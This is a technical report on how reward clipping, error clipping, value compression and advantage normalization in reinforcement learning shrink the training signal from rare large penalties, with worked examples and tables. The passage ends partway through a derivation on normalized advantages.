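# Reward clipping, advantage normalization and the gradient signal from rare large penalties

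## Rewards, advantages and an example of a rare large penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its expected total reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose actions or make predictions. Engineers use it to train robots and virtual characters, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists proximal policy optimization (PPO) among the most widely used algorithms for this purpose. Reinforcement learning is also used to refine language models after their first training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for this refinement, two of which draw on reinforcement learning.

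In these systems, the learning algorithm seldom uses rewards exactly as the environment produced them. Training code clips them to a fixed range, rescales the advantages it computes from them, and caps the size of the resulting update. These steps make learning steadier, but they also discard information about size, which is the only reason a very rare, very large penalty matters. This raises the question of whether an agent built to maximize expected reward can learn to ignore its worst outcome because of how the code processes its rewards.

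Researchers have long known of the risk in clipping, the simplest kind of reward processing. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), a paper on Atari games, warns that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. In its Pac-Man example, eating one ghost can earn 1600 points, but the clipped reward is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that a policy can be rational under the clipped reward and clearly suboptimal under the true one.

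### The basic quantities

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from that time on,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning it is usually a network with parameters $\theta$. Many agents have a second network, the critic, which predicts the expected return $V(s)$ from a state.

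Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage of the action, in the definition that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use, is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

It is positive when the action does better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and negative when it does worse.

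A batch is the set of steps that an agent collects before a round of learning, and a minibatch is the part of it used for one adjustment of the parameters. In *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the PPO file of the open-source library Stable-Baselines3, the default batch holds 2048 steps from each copy of the environment and the default minibatch holds 64 steps. The code goes through the whole batch ten times before it collects new data.

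### Learning values and learning policies

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven Atari games, has no separate policy network. It estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action and, apart from some random moves for exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate. Its training is a regression. For each stored step the algorithm forms a target from the reward and the discounted value of the best next action, and it then moves the estimate towards that target:

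$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\theta^-$ stands for earlier parameters, which the algorithm holds fixed while it computes the target. The gradient of this loss is proportional to the prediction error $y - Q$. A reward of -2000 therefore produces a gradient about two thousand times as large as an error of 1 does, which makes it hard to choose a learning rate. But the estimate that minimizes squared error is the mean of the targets, which is what an agent needs to maximize expected reward. A rare event contributes its probability times its size to that mean.

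Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The usual estimator, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it, is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big],$$

an average over the sampled steps of a batch. The first factor, the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. The second is an estimate of the advantage. It decides whether the update moves in that direction or against it, and how far.

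The hat on $\hat A_t$ matters, because nobody knows the true advantage. The standard estimator starts from one-step surprises, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the present one, and adds them up with shrinking weights:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

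With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the observed return minus the critic's prediction, which is noisy but does not depend on the critic being right. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first term of the estimator's sum remains, so the estimate is less noisy but any error in the critic directly affects it.

The choice already affects a delayed penalty. At the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise 50 steps after the action that caused it has a weight of $0.9405^{50}$, or about 0.05. The critic can compensate if it has learned to predict lower returns along the way, because the drop in value then shows up earlier, but this is hard to learn when the penalty has rarely occurred in training.

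### The shortcut example

Suppose an agent makes a single decision and the episode then ends, so that the return is simply the reward. A safe action pays 0. A shortcut pays +1 with probability 0.999 and -2000 with probability 0.001. The expected value of the shortcut is

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-2000) = 0.999 - 2 = -1.001,$$

so the safe action is right. The margin is wide by the scale of the ordinary rewards, but it rests entirely on the rare outcome. Write $M$ for the size of the penalty. The shortcut is the worse choice only while $0.001M$ exceeds 0.999, that is, while $M$ is above 999. Processing that makes the penalty look smaller than 999 times the ordinary gain turns a bad gamble into an attractive one, even if the penalty still looks large.

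Suppose an agent currently chooses the shortcut half the time and has an accurate critic, so that $V = 0.5 \times (-1.001) = -0.5005$. Its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the shortcut. The score function is then +0.5 for a sampled shortcut and -0.5 for a sampled safe action. Each outcome's contribution to the average policy gradient is the product of its frequency, score and advantage.

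| Sampled outcome | Frequency | Advantage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, reward +1 | 0.4995 | +1.5005 | +0.3747 |
| Shortcut, reward -2000 | 0.0005 | -1999.4995 | -0.4999 |
| Safe action, reward 0 | 0.5 | +0.5005 | -0.1251 |

The contributions add up to about -0.25, so the update correctly makes the agent less likely to take the shortcut. Without the middle row, the sum would be about +0.25. One sample in two thousand changes the sign of the update, but only because its advantage is more than a thousand times as large as that of the other samples.

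### The path from reward to update

Between the environment and the parameters, a typical PPO agent puts a reward through six stages, in this order:

1. Reward clipping replaces every reward outside a fixed range, usually -1 to 1, by the nearest end of the range.
2. Advantage estimation combines the rewards with the critic's predictions into one number per sampled action.
3. Advantage normalization subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the batch standard deviation.
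4. Ratio clipping stops rewarding further change once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%.
5. Gradient-norm clipping shortens the gradient vector if its length exceeds a limit, commonly 0.5.
6. Adam, the optimizer, scales each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's squared gradients.

Few agents follow this list exactly. DQN computes no advantages, so it skips the middle stages, and Mnih and colleagues used a different optimizer, RMSProp. The clipping range also varies. According to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a line-by-line reconstruction of OpenAI's official PPO code, the Atari version keeps only the sign of each reward. The version for simulated robots first divides rewards by a running standard deviation of the discounted return and then clips them, usually to between -10 and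 10. According to the same source, the code normalizes advantages within each minibatch rather than over the whole batch, so "batch" in the third stage often means a few dozen samples.

The PPO paper proposes ratio clipping and recommends Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists reward clipping and gradient-norm clipping among the steps that the standard code performs but the PPO paper barely describes or omits. The training function in Stable-Baselines3 runs the third to sixth stages in sequence for every minibatch, while reward clipping in the official code happens earlier, in a wrapper around the environment. Someone who inspects only the learning algorithm can therefore miss reward clipping, and knowing that an agent "used PPO" is not enough to tell how its rewards were processed.

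Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards because scores differ greatly between games and they wanted to use one learning rate for all of them. They acknowledged that clipping keeps the agent from distinguishing rewards of different sizes. The evidence for advantage normalization is mixed. An ICLR Blog Track post cites a large comparison on simulated robots in which normalizing each minibatch made little difference. However, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that PPO solved a task with sparse rewards in 11 of 20 runs with normalization and in none of 20 without it. That comparison was descriptive and not one of the study's registered tests, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The benefit seems to depend on the task, so an engineer worried about rare penalties cannot assume that turning normalization off will do no harm.

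The case for reward clipping is weaker on robot tasks. An ICLR Blog Track post finds no clear evidence that clipping helps once the code has already rescaled the rewards. Engstrom and colleagues found that code-level steps account for most of PPO's gain in reward over its predecessor, trust region policy optimization. But their full ablation tested every on/off combination of only four of the nine steps they listed, and neither reward clipping nor gradient-norm clipping was among the four.

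### Missing penalties and shrunken penalties

An agent can fail to learn from a rare large penalty because the penalty never occurs in the training data, or because it occurs but processing shrinks it. This report covers the second case.

Changing the clipping range can't help if the rare penalty never appears in the sampled data. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that when failures are extremely rare, any method that relies on plain random trials will fail to provide the guarantees that a highly reliable system needs, and it places perhaps 99% of the reinforcement learning literature of its day in that group. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studied agents looking for a cooperative partner when most candidates will not cooperate. Gradient information became scarcer as significant events became rarer, and policy-gradient methods struggled where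 an evolution strategy, which searches over whole policies, did not. The rare events in that study were single positive rewards, and an agent that misses those only fails to improve. If it misses a penalty, it may keep collecting small gains from the action that risks the penalty.

The shortcut example illustrates the difference between the two problems. If the agent always takes the shortcut, most single updates contain no penalty. The probability of no penalty is $0.999^{64}$, or about 94%, for a minibatch of 64 samples and about 13% for a batch of 2048. Over a million steps, the length of the robot-control runs in the PPO paper, the same agent would still meet the penalty about a thousand times. That is enough data, provided that the few updates containing the penalty can outweigh the many that don't. If the probability of a penalty were one in ten million instead, the agent would have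 about a 90% chance of finishing the run without one, and how the code treats large rewards would hardly matter.

It is easy to find applied work that shrinks the penalties an agent does receive. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) describes an agent that switches parts of a power grid under wildfire risk. Steps with line failures bring penalties orders of magnitude larger than typical steps. Before estimating advantages, the code subtracts the episode's mean reward from every reward and divides the result by the episode's standard deviation, which is larger in an episode with a failure. The stated reasons are that without this step, the scale of the rewards would set the size of the gradients and the critic would have harder targets to learn. With it, the same learning rate and clipping range worked for grids of 54 and 138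 nodes. Evaluation uses the raw rewards, so a line failure counts at full size in the agent's score but not in its training signal.

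## How fixed clipping of rewards and errors changes which action looks best

Reward clipping uses limits that don't depend on the data the agent collects, so we can calculate its effect on the shortcut example with simple arithmetic. The same is true of error clipping, which leaves the rewards unchanged and limits the prediction error that a value network learns from. DQN introduced both to deep reinforcement learning, and later researchers tried to replace them with smooth, invertible functions that compress large values.

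### Why DQN clipped its rewards

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that they could use one learning rate for all seven of their Atari games. During training, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to -1, and left zeros unchanged, but they scored the trained agents on the unmodified games. They acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing rewards of different sizes. This may be tolerable in a game with many small rewards, but a rare large penalty differs from an ordinary one only in size, and clipping removes that difference.

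Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for clipping rewards, and the same drawback, for the later 2015 version of DQN. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, that version also clipped prediction errors to the same range, between -1 and 1.

### The clipped objective

With rewards clipped to between -1 and 1, the -2000 in the shortcut example becomes -1 and the other rewards stay as they are. The expected clipped reward of the shortcut is

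$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-1) = +0.998.$$

The safe action still gives a reward of 0, so an agent that learns the clipped values perfectly always takes the shortcut, and more data only reinforces that choice.

For a general penalty of size $M \ge 1$ and probability $p$, the two conditions for preferring the shortcut are

$$\text{true rewards: } (1-p) - pM > 0 \iff M < \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad \text{clipped rewards: } (1-p) - p > 0 \iff p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

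The second condition does not depend on $M$. At $p = 0.001$, the shortcut stops being worth taking once $M$ exceeds 999, but the clipped agent takes it whether $M$ is 1000 or a billion. Similarly, a penalty of 2000 justifies refusing the shortcut once $p$ exceeds 1/2001, or about 0.05%, while the clipped agent accepts it until $p$ reaches 50%.

Widening the clipping range helps only if the limit is large enough relative to the ordinary reward. With limits of $-c$ and $c$, the shortcut's value is $(1-p) - pc$, which at $p = 0.001$ turns negative when $c$ passes 999. The range of -10 to 10 that is common in robot control gives +0.989 if the ordinary gain is still 1 before clipping. Because the ratio is what matters, an engineer could instead divide all rewards by 2000 before clipping. Nothing would then be clipped and the order of the two actions would be preserved, but ordinary gradients would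 be very small. This doesn't work with the 2013 rule, which keeps only the sign and turns a gain of 0.0005 back into 1. Atari scores are whole numbers, so on those games the 2013 rule gives the same results as clipping to between -1 and 1.

Over a long run, the clipped agent maximizes how often it gets positive rewards minus how often it gets negative ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* describes this as optimizing the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. A typical run of 1000 shortcuts contains 999 gains and one penalty, which total -1001 before clipping and +998 after it. The clipped total also depends on how the task's designer divides a penalty among steps. A 2000-point penalty counts as -1 if it falls in one step, but as -20 before discounting if it is split into 100 points on each of 20 steps.

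Clipping can also do milder damage by making unequal actions look equally good. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins hit. Clipping makes one pin worth as much as ten, so any policy that hits something is optimal. Clipping never ranks a smaller reward above a larger one, so when each action leads to one certain reward, it can create ties but cannot reverse a preference. A reversal can occur only when an action's value sums several rewards or, as in the shortcut example, averages several possible outcomes.

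One might hope that a catastrophe which ends the episode would still deter a clipped agent, because it forfeits everything the agent would have earned later. It does, up to a point. Suppose the agent faces the shortcut choice again and again until the penalty ends the episode. Clipped rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$ can never add up to more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the forfeited future is worth at most 99 after one step of discounting. Taking the shortcut once instead of the safe action then changes the expected return by at least

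$$0.998 - 0.001 \times 99 \approx +0.90.$$

The agent still takes the shortcut. Losing future rewards can deter the agent as much as a penalty of about a hundred ordinary gains, but the shortcut example needs a penalty of 999. This deterrent may partly explain why clipping works in games where the player loses a life after a mistake.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* calls clipping a good heuristic for Atari that does not carry over to other domains. In Pong, where every point is worth 1 or -1, clipping changes nothing. Dann and Thangarajah add that clipping prevents large rewards late in a task from overwhelming what the agent learns about small rewards early on. It does this by reducing large rewards to the clipping limit, which also hides the size of a rare large penalty.

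### Clipping errors instead of rewards

Now suppose that the rewards stay at full size and the code clips only the error. This amounts to replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, which Pohlen and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le 1, \\ |x| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss with a threshold of 1 has a slope equal to the error when the error is between -1 and 1, and a slope of exactly 1 or -1 otherwise. Statisticians call such losses robust because they stop a few outliers from dragging a fitted curve away from the rest of the data. Here the rare large penalty is the outlier, so the loss limits its effect on the estimated value of an action.

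Training stops moving the estimate $q$ of the shortcut's value once the clipped errors balance. With $q$ a little below 1, the common outcome gives a small positive error $1 - q$, and the penalty gives an error of about -2001, which counts as -1:

$$0.999\,(1 - q) - 0.001 \times 1 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.998}{0.999} \approx +0.999.$$

Without error clipping, the second term would be $0.001\,(-2000 - q)$ and the terms would balance at $q = -1.001$. Error clipping alone is therefore enough to make the agent prefer the shortcut. The 2015 version of DQN, which clips both rewards and errors, also arrives at +0.999.

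This value is close to the median of the outcomes, which minimizes the absolute error. For the shortcut, the median is +1 for every $p$ below one half, because it depends on which outcome lies in the middle and not on how far away the others are. Minimizing the Huber loss gives an estimate between the median and the mean. If the errors are clipped at $\tau$ instead of 1, the balance point is $q = 1 - \tau p/(1-p)$ as long as only the penalty's error exceeds the limit. As $\tau$ approaches 0, $q$ approaches the median. At $p = 0.001$, the estimate turns negative when $\tau$ passes 999, the same threshold as for reward clipping.

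Reward clipping and error clipping are different operations, although they make the same action look best in the shortcut example. The table gives the shortcut's value at several penalty probabilities, with a penalty of 2000 and both clipping limits set to 1.

| Probability of the penalty | True mean | Reward clipping | Error clipping | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +0.80 | +0.9998 | +0.9999 | +1 |
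| 0.001 | -1.00 | +0.998 | +0.999 | +1 |
| 0.1 | -199.1 | +0.80 | +0.89 | +1 |
| 0.4 | -799.4 | +0.20 | +0.33 | +1 |
| 0.6 | -1199.6 | -0.20 | -1999.3 | -2000 |

Under reward clipping, the value falls linearly as $p$ rises. The agent weighs the probabilities correctly but treats the penalty as 1. Error clipping keeps the true outcomes but gives the less likely one too little weight. When the penalty of 2000 has a probability of one in a thousand, the estimate is +0.999, which would be the correct mean if the probability were about one in two million. Once the penalty becomes the more likely outcome, the other outcome gets too little weight, and the estimate drops to nearly -2000.

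Because of this difference, error clipping can change which action the agent chooses even when all rewards are already within the reward-clipping range. Suppose one action gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and -1 with probability 0.4, while another always gives 0.25. The first action's mean reward is 0.2, so the second is better. With errors clipped at 1, however, the agent's estimate for the first action settles at 1/3, so it chooses that action.

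All of these balance points assume that the target is just the reward. In longer tasks, DQN's target also includes the network's own earlier predictions. Patterson, Liao and White (2022) point out in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that the clipped update then doesn't follow the gradient of any known loss, and they describe where it settles as an open question. The one-step problem still occurs in these tasks, though. If an action leads with probability 0.001 to a state that the network correctly values at -2000, the errors for that action are as skewed as before, and clipping affects them in the same way.

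Patterson and colleagues nevertheless favour robust losses. In their example, an agent walks along a cliff. It receives a reward of −1 per step and a very large negative reward if it steps over the edge. It only has to learn that stepping over is worse than walking on, but a squared error makes the network spend its limited capacity on the exact size of that penalty, possibly at the expense of accuracy elsewhere. Their argument holds if the fall is certain, because any sufficiently bad value gives the correct action. But if the path near the edge carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping, the choice between that short path and a detour depends on the size of the penalty, which they consider unnecessary to learn exactly.

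Their own remedy avoids this problem by changing the order of two operations. DQN clips the error of each sample and then averages. Patterson and colleagues average the errors in a state first and apply the Huber function to the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\delta) \mid s\big] \quad\text{against}\quad \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s]\big).$$

The second expression is smallest when the average error is zero, so an agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state learns the true mean and values the shortcut at -1.001. Robustness then matters only when a network cannot fit every state, where it affects how the network divides its errors among them. The computation is harder because a single sample is not enough to determine the average error in a state, so the method has to learn that average with an additional variable.

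In one test by Patterson and colleagues, the agent has a 1% chance of ending immediately with -1000 from the starting state and otherwise enters a random walk of 49 states. The averaged Huber loss gave slightly lower value errors than the squared loss. This result is encouraging but limited, because the measure pools errors from many states and the agent had no decision to make. They also cite wider tests of ordinary error clipping, in which the stability gain reported for DQN did not appear consistently.

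### Compressing values and undoing the compression

Clipping destroys information that nothing later in the process can recover. A gentler approach squeezes large values with a function that has an inverse, lets the network learn the squeezed values and expands them again when the agent needs them. Pohlen and colleagues use a square root with a small linear term,

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\big) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01,$$

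and train the network towards $h\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}(Q(s',a'))\big)$. The rewards enter at full size, and only the finished target shrinks. A stronger compressor, symlog, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the first description of the agent DreamerV3:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \operatorname{symexp}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\big(e^{|x|} - 1\big).$$

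Symlog leaves values near zero almost unchanged and turns -2000 into about -7.6. Its inverse, symexp, restores any single number exactly.

The trouble is that a network trained with squared error outputs the mean of its targets, and here the targets are compressed. In the shortcut example the network learns

$$0.999 \times \ln 2 - 0.001 \times \ln 2001 \approx 0.6925 - 0.0076 = 0.6849,$$

and expanding this gives $e^{0.6849} - 1 \approx +0.98$. The true mean is -1.001. Each outcome could be recovered perfectly, but the average of the compressed outcomes is not the compressed average.

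The next table compares the processing rules at $p = 0.001$, assuming squared error for the two compressors. The second column gives the ratio of the penalty of 2000 to the gain of 1 after both are processed, and the last column gives the smallest penalty that would make the agent refuse the shortcut.

| Processing | Penalty relative to gain | Learned value of the shortcut | Penalty needed for refusal |
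|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2000 | -1.001 | 999 |
| Square root, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 150 | +0.83 | about 26,000 |
| Square root, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 110 | +0.87 | about 100,000 |
| Symlog | 11 | +0.98 | about $10^{300}$ |
| Reward clipping to ±1 | 1 | +0.998 | none is enough |

The linear term in the square-root transform dominates for very large values, so a large enough penalty can still change which action looks best. Symlog has no such term, so although it is invertible, it behaves almost like clipping for choices between gambles.

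van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias for a plain logarithm and positive rewards. It follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so that random gains look smaller than they are. Symlog and the square-root transform are mirror-symmetric about zero, and for losses the inequality turns around: random losses look less bad than they are. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of +2000 and otherwise a loss of 1 has a true value of +1.001 and a symlog value of -0.98. The agent would pass up the rare prize as readily as it risks the rare disaster.

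The full algorithm of Pohlen and colleagues reduces the penalty's influence more than the table suggests, because it also applies the Huber loss to the compressed errors. The penalty's error in compressed units is about -64, which counts as only -1 in the update, so the estimate rises from +0.83 to about +0.997. Their agent also replays surprising steps more often, which restores some of the penalty's weight, by an amount that depends on the details of the replay.

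Compression preserves the order of the actions in two cases. The first is when every action has one certain outcome. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the network then converges to $h$ applied to the correct values, for any strictly increasing $h$. The order is preserved because there is nothing to average and $h$ is increasing. The second case is when $h$ multiplies by a positive constant, where they prove the same convergence in a random environment. Adding a constant also preserves the order, since the mean of $ar + b$ is $a$ times the mean of $r$ plus $b$. The same is therefore true of any affine transform with positive $a$, including the one in Pop-Art, which shifts and scales the targets with running statistics.

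The first case requires an outcome to be certain given what the agent can observe, and Mnih and colleagues note that many different states of an Atari game look the same on the current screen. If a hidden timer decides whether the shortcut fails, the agent has to average over the timer's possible values. For random environments, Pohlen and colleagues prove that learning still converges under a condition on the discount factor. As Dann and Thangarajah restate it, $\gamma$ must be below $1/(L_h L_{h^{-1}})$, where the two constants are the steepest slopes of $h$ and of its inverse. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ these are 0.51 and 100, so the guarantee covers discount factors below about 0.02, but the agent used 0.999. A guarantee of convergence also would not make the learned values unbiased.

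Affine transforms avoid the bias, but they leave the ratio between large and small rewards unchanged, which is the problem compression was meant to solve. Dann and Thangarajah built a test called Ponglantis, in which a player who scores 10 points at Pong moves on to the game Atlantis, where rewards are about 1000 times larger. An agent with Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase, while DQN with square-root compression eventually made some progress in Atlantis.

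### When only the critic uses compressed values

So far the agent has chosen actions by comparing learned values. In PPO the policy learns from advantages, and the critic only supplies the prediction to subtract from the observed return. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, trained PPO's critic on symlog returns and converted its outputs back to the original scale before use. The penalty still enters the advantage at full size. For the agent that takes the shortcut half the time, such a critic would predict about +0.41 instead of -0.50. The average policy gradient would still be correct at -0.25, because the scores of the two actions average to zero, so subtracting the same constant from all rewards doesn't change it.

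One of their results fits this reasoning. On the game Breakout, performance dropped only slightly when they restricted the critic's output to a range too narrow to express the actual returns. The protection weakens when the penalty arrives many steps after the action and $\lambda$ is below 1. The advantage then depends partly on the critic's values for the states in between, and if those values are too high, the advantage understates the penalty. Symlog greatly improved PPO on Atari games without reward clipping, though plain clipping remained a strong baseline.

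### Critics that predict a distribution

Many newer agents have a critic that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of values, called bins, instead of a single number. A target between two bins becomes two weights, one on each bin, that make the bins' weighted average equal the target. This encoding is called two-hot because only two weights are nonzero. The critic learns to predict these weights as a classifier would.

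This removes the bias only if the code inverts the transform before it takes the average. The planning agent MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), compresses its targets with the square-root transform at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and spreads them over 601 bins from -300 to 300. To read out a value, it averages the bins and then inverts the transform. The first version of DreamerV3 does the same with 255 evenly spaced bins from -20 to 20 in symlog units, and applies symexp to the average. Both methods therefore keep the full bias, with MuZero's giving +0.87 for the shortcut and DreamerV3's giving +0.98.

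The formulation changed by the time of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The bins themselves now lie at $\operatorname{symexp}(-20), \dots, \operatorname{symexp}(20)$, closely packed around zero and far apart at the ends, and the prediction is the average of these uncompressed values:

$$\text{2023: } \hat v = \operatorname{symexp}\Big(\sum_i p_i b_i\Big), \qquad \text{2025: } \hat v = \sum_i p_i \operatorname{symexp}(b_i).$$

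With well-learned probabilities, the second formula gives $0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-2000) = -1.001$, yet the gradients stay small. When the penalty occurs, the classification loss raises the logits of the bins near -2000 with a gradient of at most 1, however large $M$ is. Each ordinary outcome lowers those logits in proportion to the bins' current probability. These updates balance on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. The critic therefore learns the penalty's frequency from the gradients, and the penalty's size enters only when the critic computes a value from the probabilities.

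In DreamerV3, this change also affects the learned reward predictor, which uses the same two-hot method as the critic. The policy trains on imagined sequences that take their rewards from this predictor. If the state shows whether the shortcut failed, the predictor can assign each outcome its own reward. Otherwise, the 2023 formula makes the imagined reward +0.98, and the policy's training includes no real -2000 reward to correct it.

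Even with an unbiased formula, the value is accurate only if the predicted probabilities are. A two-hot critic gives the shortcut a negative value only if it predicts a penalty probability above 1/2001, about half the true value. A network that has learned 0.0004 instead of 0.001 values the shortcut at +0.2. Errors in the outermost bins have an even larger effect. These bins lie at about ±485 million, so a stray probability of one in a hundred million on one of them moves the value by almost 5. The range of the bins also limits how large a penalty the critic can represent. Sullivan and colleagues used bins from -1000 to 1000 in some of their tests without symlog. If a penalty of 2000 has to go into the -1000 bin, the shortcut's value is only just negative, at -0.001.

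Two other methods limit the targets while keeping the mean. Van Seijen and colleagues move the current estimate a small step towards the new target in ordinary units before taking the logarithm. If the step is small enough, the logarithm is nearly a straight line over it, and the bias disappears. With a penalty of 2000, however, the step size must be well below 1/2000, so learning is slow.

Dann and Thangarajah's agent, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into components between -1 and 1, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It learns the expected value of each component and computes their weighted sum. A reward of -2000 sets the first ten components to -1 and the eleventh to about -0.95. For the shortcut, the first component has an expected value of +0.998, the same as reward clipping would give. The other ten have expected values of about -0.001 each, and after weighting they contribute -1.999,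 which brings the total to the correct -1.001. Spectral DQN did markedly better than Pop-Art and square-root compression on Ponglantis, a test designed to show the weakness of those methods. For a rare penalty, it has the same difficulty as the two-hot critic, because the decision depends on the network distinguishing -0.001 from zero.

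## How dividing by the batch standard deviation caps a single large penalty

Reward clipping and error clipping use limits that an engineer sets in advance. Advantage normalization has no such limits. It takes its scale from the batch itself, so a large penalty enlarges the number that the code then divides it by. For a batch of $N$ estimated advantages, the formula is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\hat A_i - \bar A}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \bar A = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat A_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N (\hat A_j - \bar A)^2,$$

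where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) lists this operation, applied to each minibatch, among the kinds of normalization that many implementations perform without always reporting them.

### The square-root bound

No value in a batch of $N$ can lie more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the batch mean. To prove this, write $d_i = \hat A_i - \bar A$ for the deviations. They add up to zero, so any one of them equals minus the sum of the others, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

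$$d_j^2 = \Big(\sum_{i \ne j} d_i\Big)^2 \le (N-1)\sum_{i\neq j} d_i^2 = (N-1)\,(N\sigma^2 - d_j^2).$$

Collecting the $d_j^2$ terms on the left gives $N d_j^2 \le (N-1)N\sigma^2$, so $|d_j| \le \sigma\sqrt{N-1}$. A value reaches the bound exactly when all the other values are equal. Statisticians call this result Samuelson's inequality, and *Some central moments inequalities with applications* (2025) states it as a lower limit on the variance. Some code divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes the bound $(N-1)/\sqrt N$ standard deviations. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) uses this form.

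For a minibatch of 64, the bound is $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.94$. Suppose a minibatch of this size from the shortcut example contains 32 safe actions, 31 shortcuts with a reward of +1 and one shortcut that failed. The table shows how normalization changes this minibatch for penalties of different sizes.

| Size of the penalty | Batch standard deviation | Penalty after normalization | Gap between +1 and 0 after normalization |
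|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | -2.77 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.39 | -7.42 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 12.5 | -7.93 | 0.08 |
| 2000 | 248 | -7.94 | 0.004 |
| 2,000,000 | 248,000 | -7.94 | 0.000004 |

A penalty of 100 already comes within 0.1% of the cap, so making it larger has almost no further effect on its normalized advantage. But a larger penalty does shrink the normalized differences among the other samples in the batch. A penalty of 2000 raises the standard deviation to about 248, so an ordinary difference of 1 becomes 0.004 after normalization, compared with 2 in a batch without the penalty, where the standard deviation is about 0.5. The agent therefore learns almost nothing about its ordinary choices from a batch with such a large penalty.

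Unlike reward clipping, normalization preserves the relative spacing of rewards within a batch. It shifts every advantage by the same amount and divides it by the same number, so the penalty remains 2000 times as far from zero reward as the gain is. Normalization does distort relative sizes across batches, because the code divides the batches that contain a penalty by 248 and the others by 0.5.

### The shortcut example with normalized advantages

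The agent from the earlier example chooses each action half the time, and the true policy gradient on the shortcut's log-odds is -0.25. The example has only one state, so the critic predicts the same value for every sample, and subtracting the batch mean cancels that value. The rewards can therefore be used in place of the advantages.

In an event-free batch the only rewards are 1 and 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the normalized update equals the batch standard deviation times the difference between the mean scores of the rewarded and unrewarded samples. Here those scores are +0.5 and -0.5, so the difference is 1. With $k$ shortcuts in the batch, the update is

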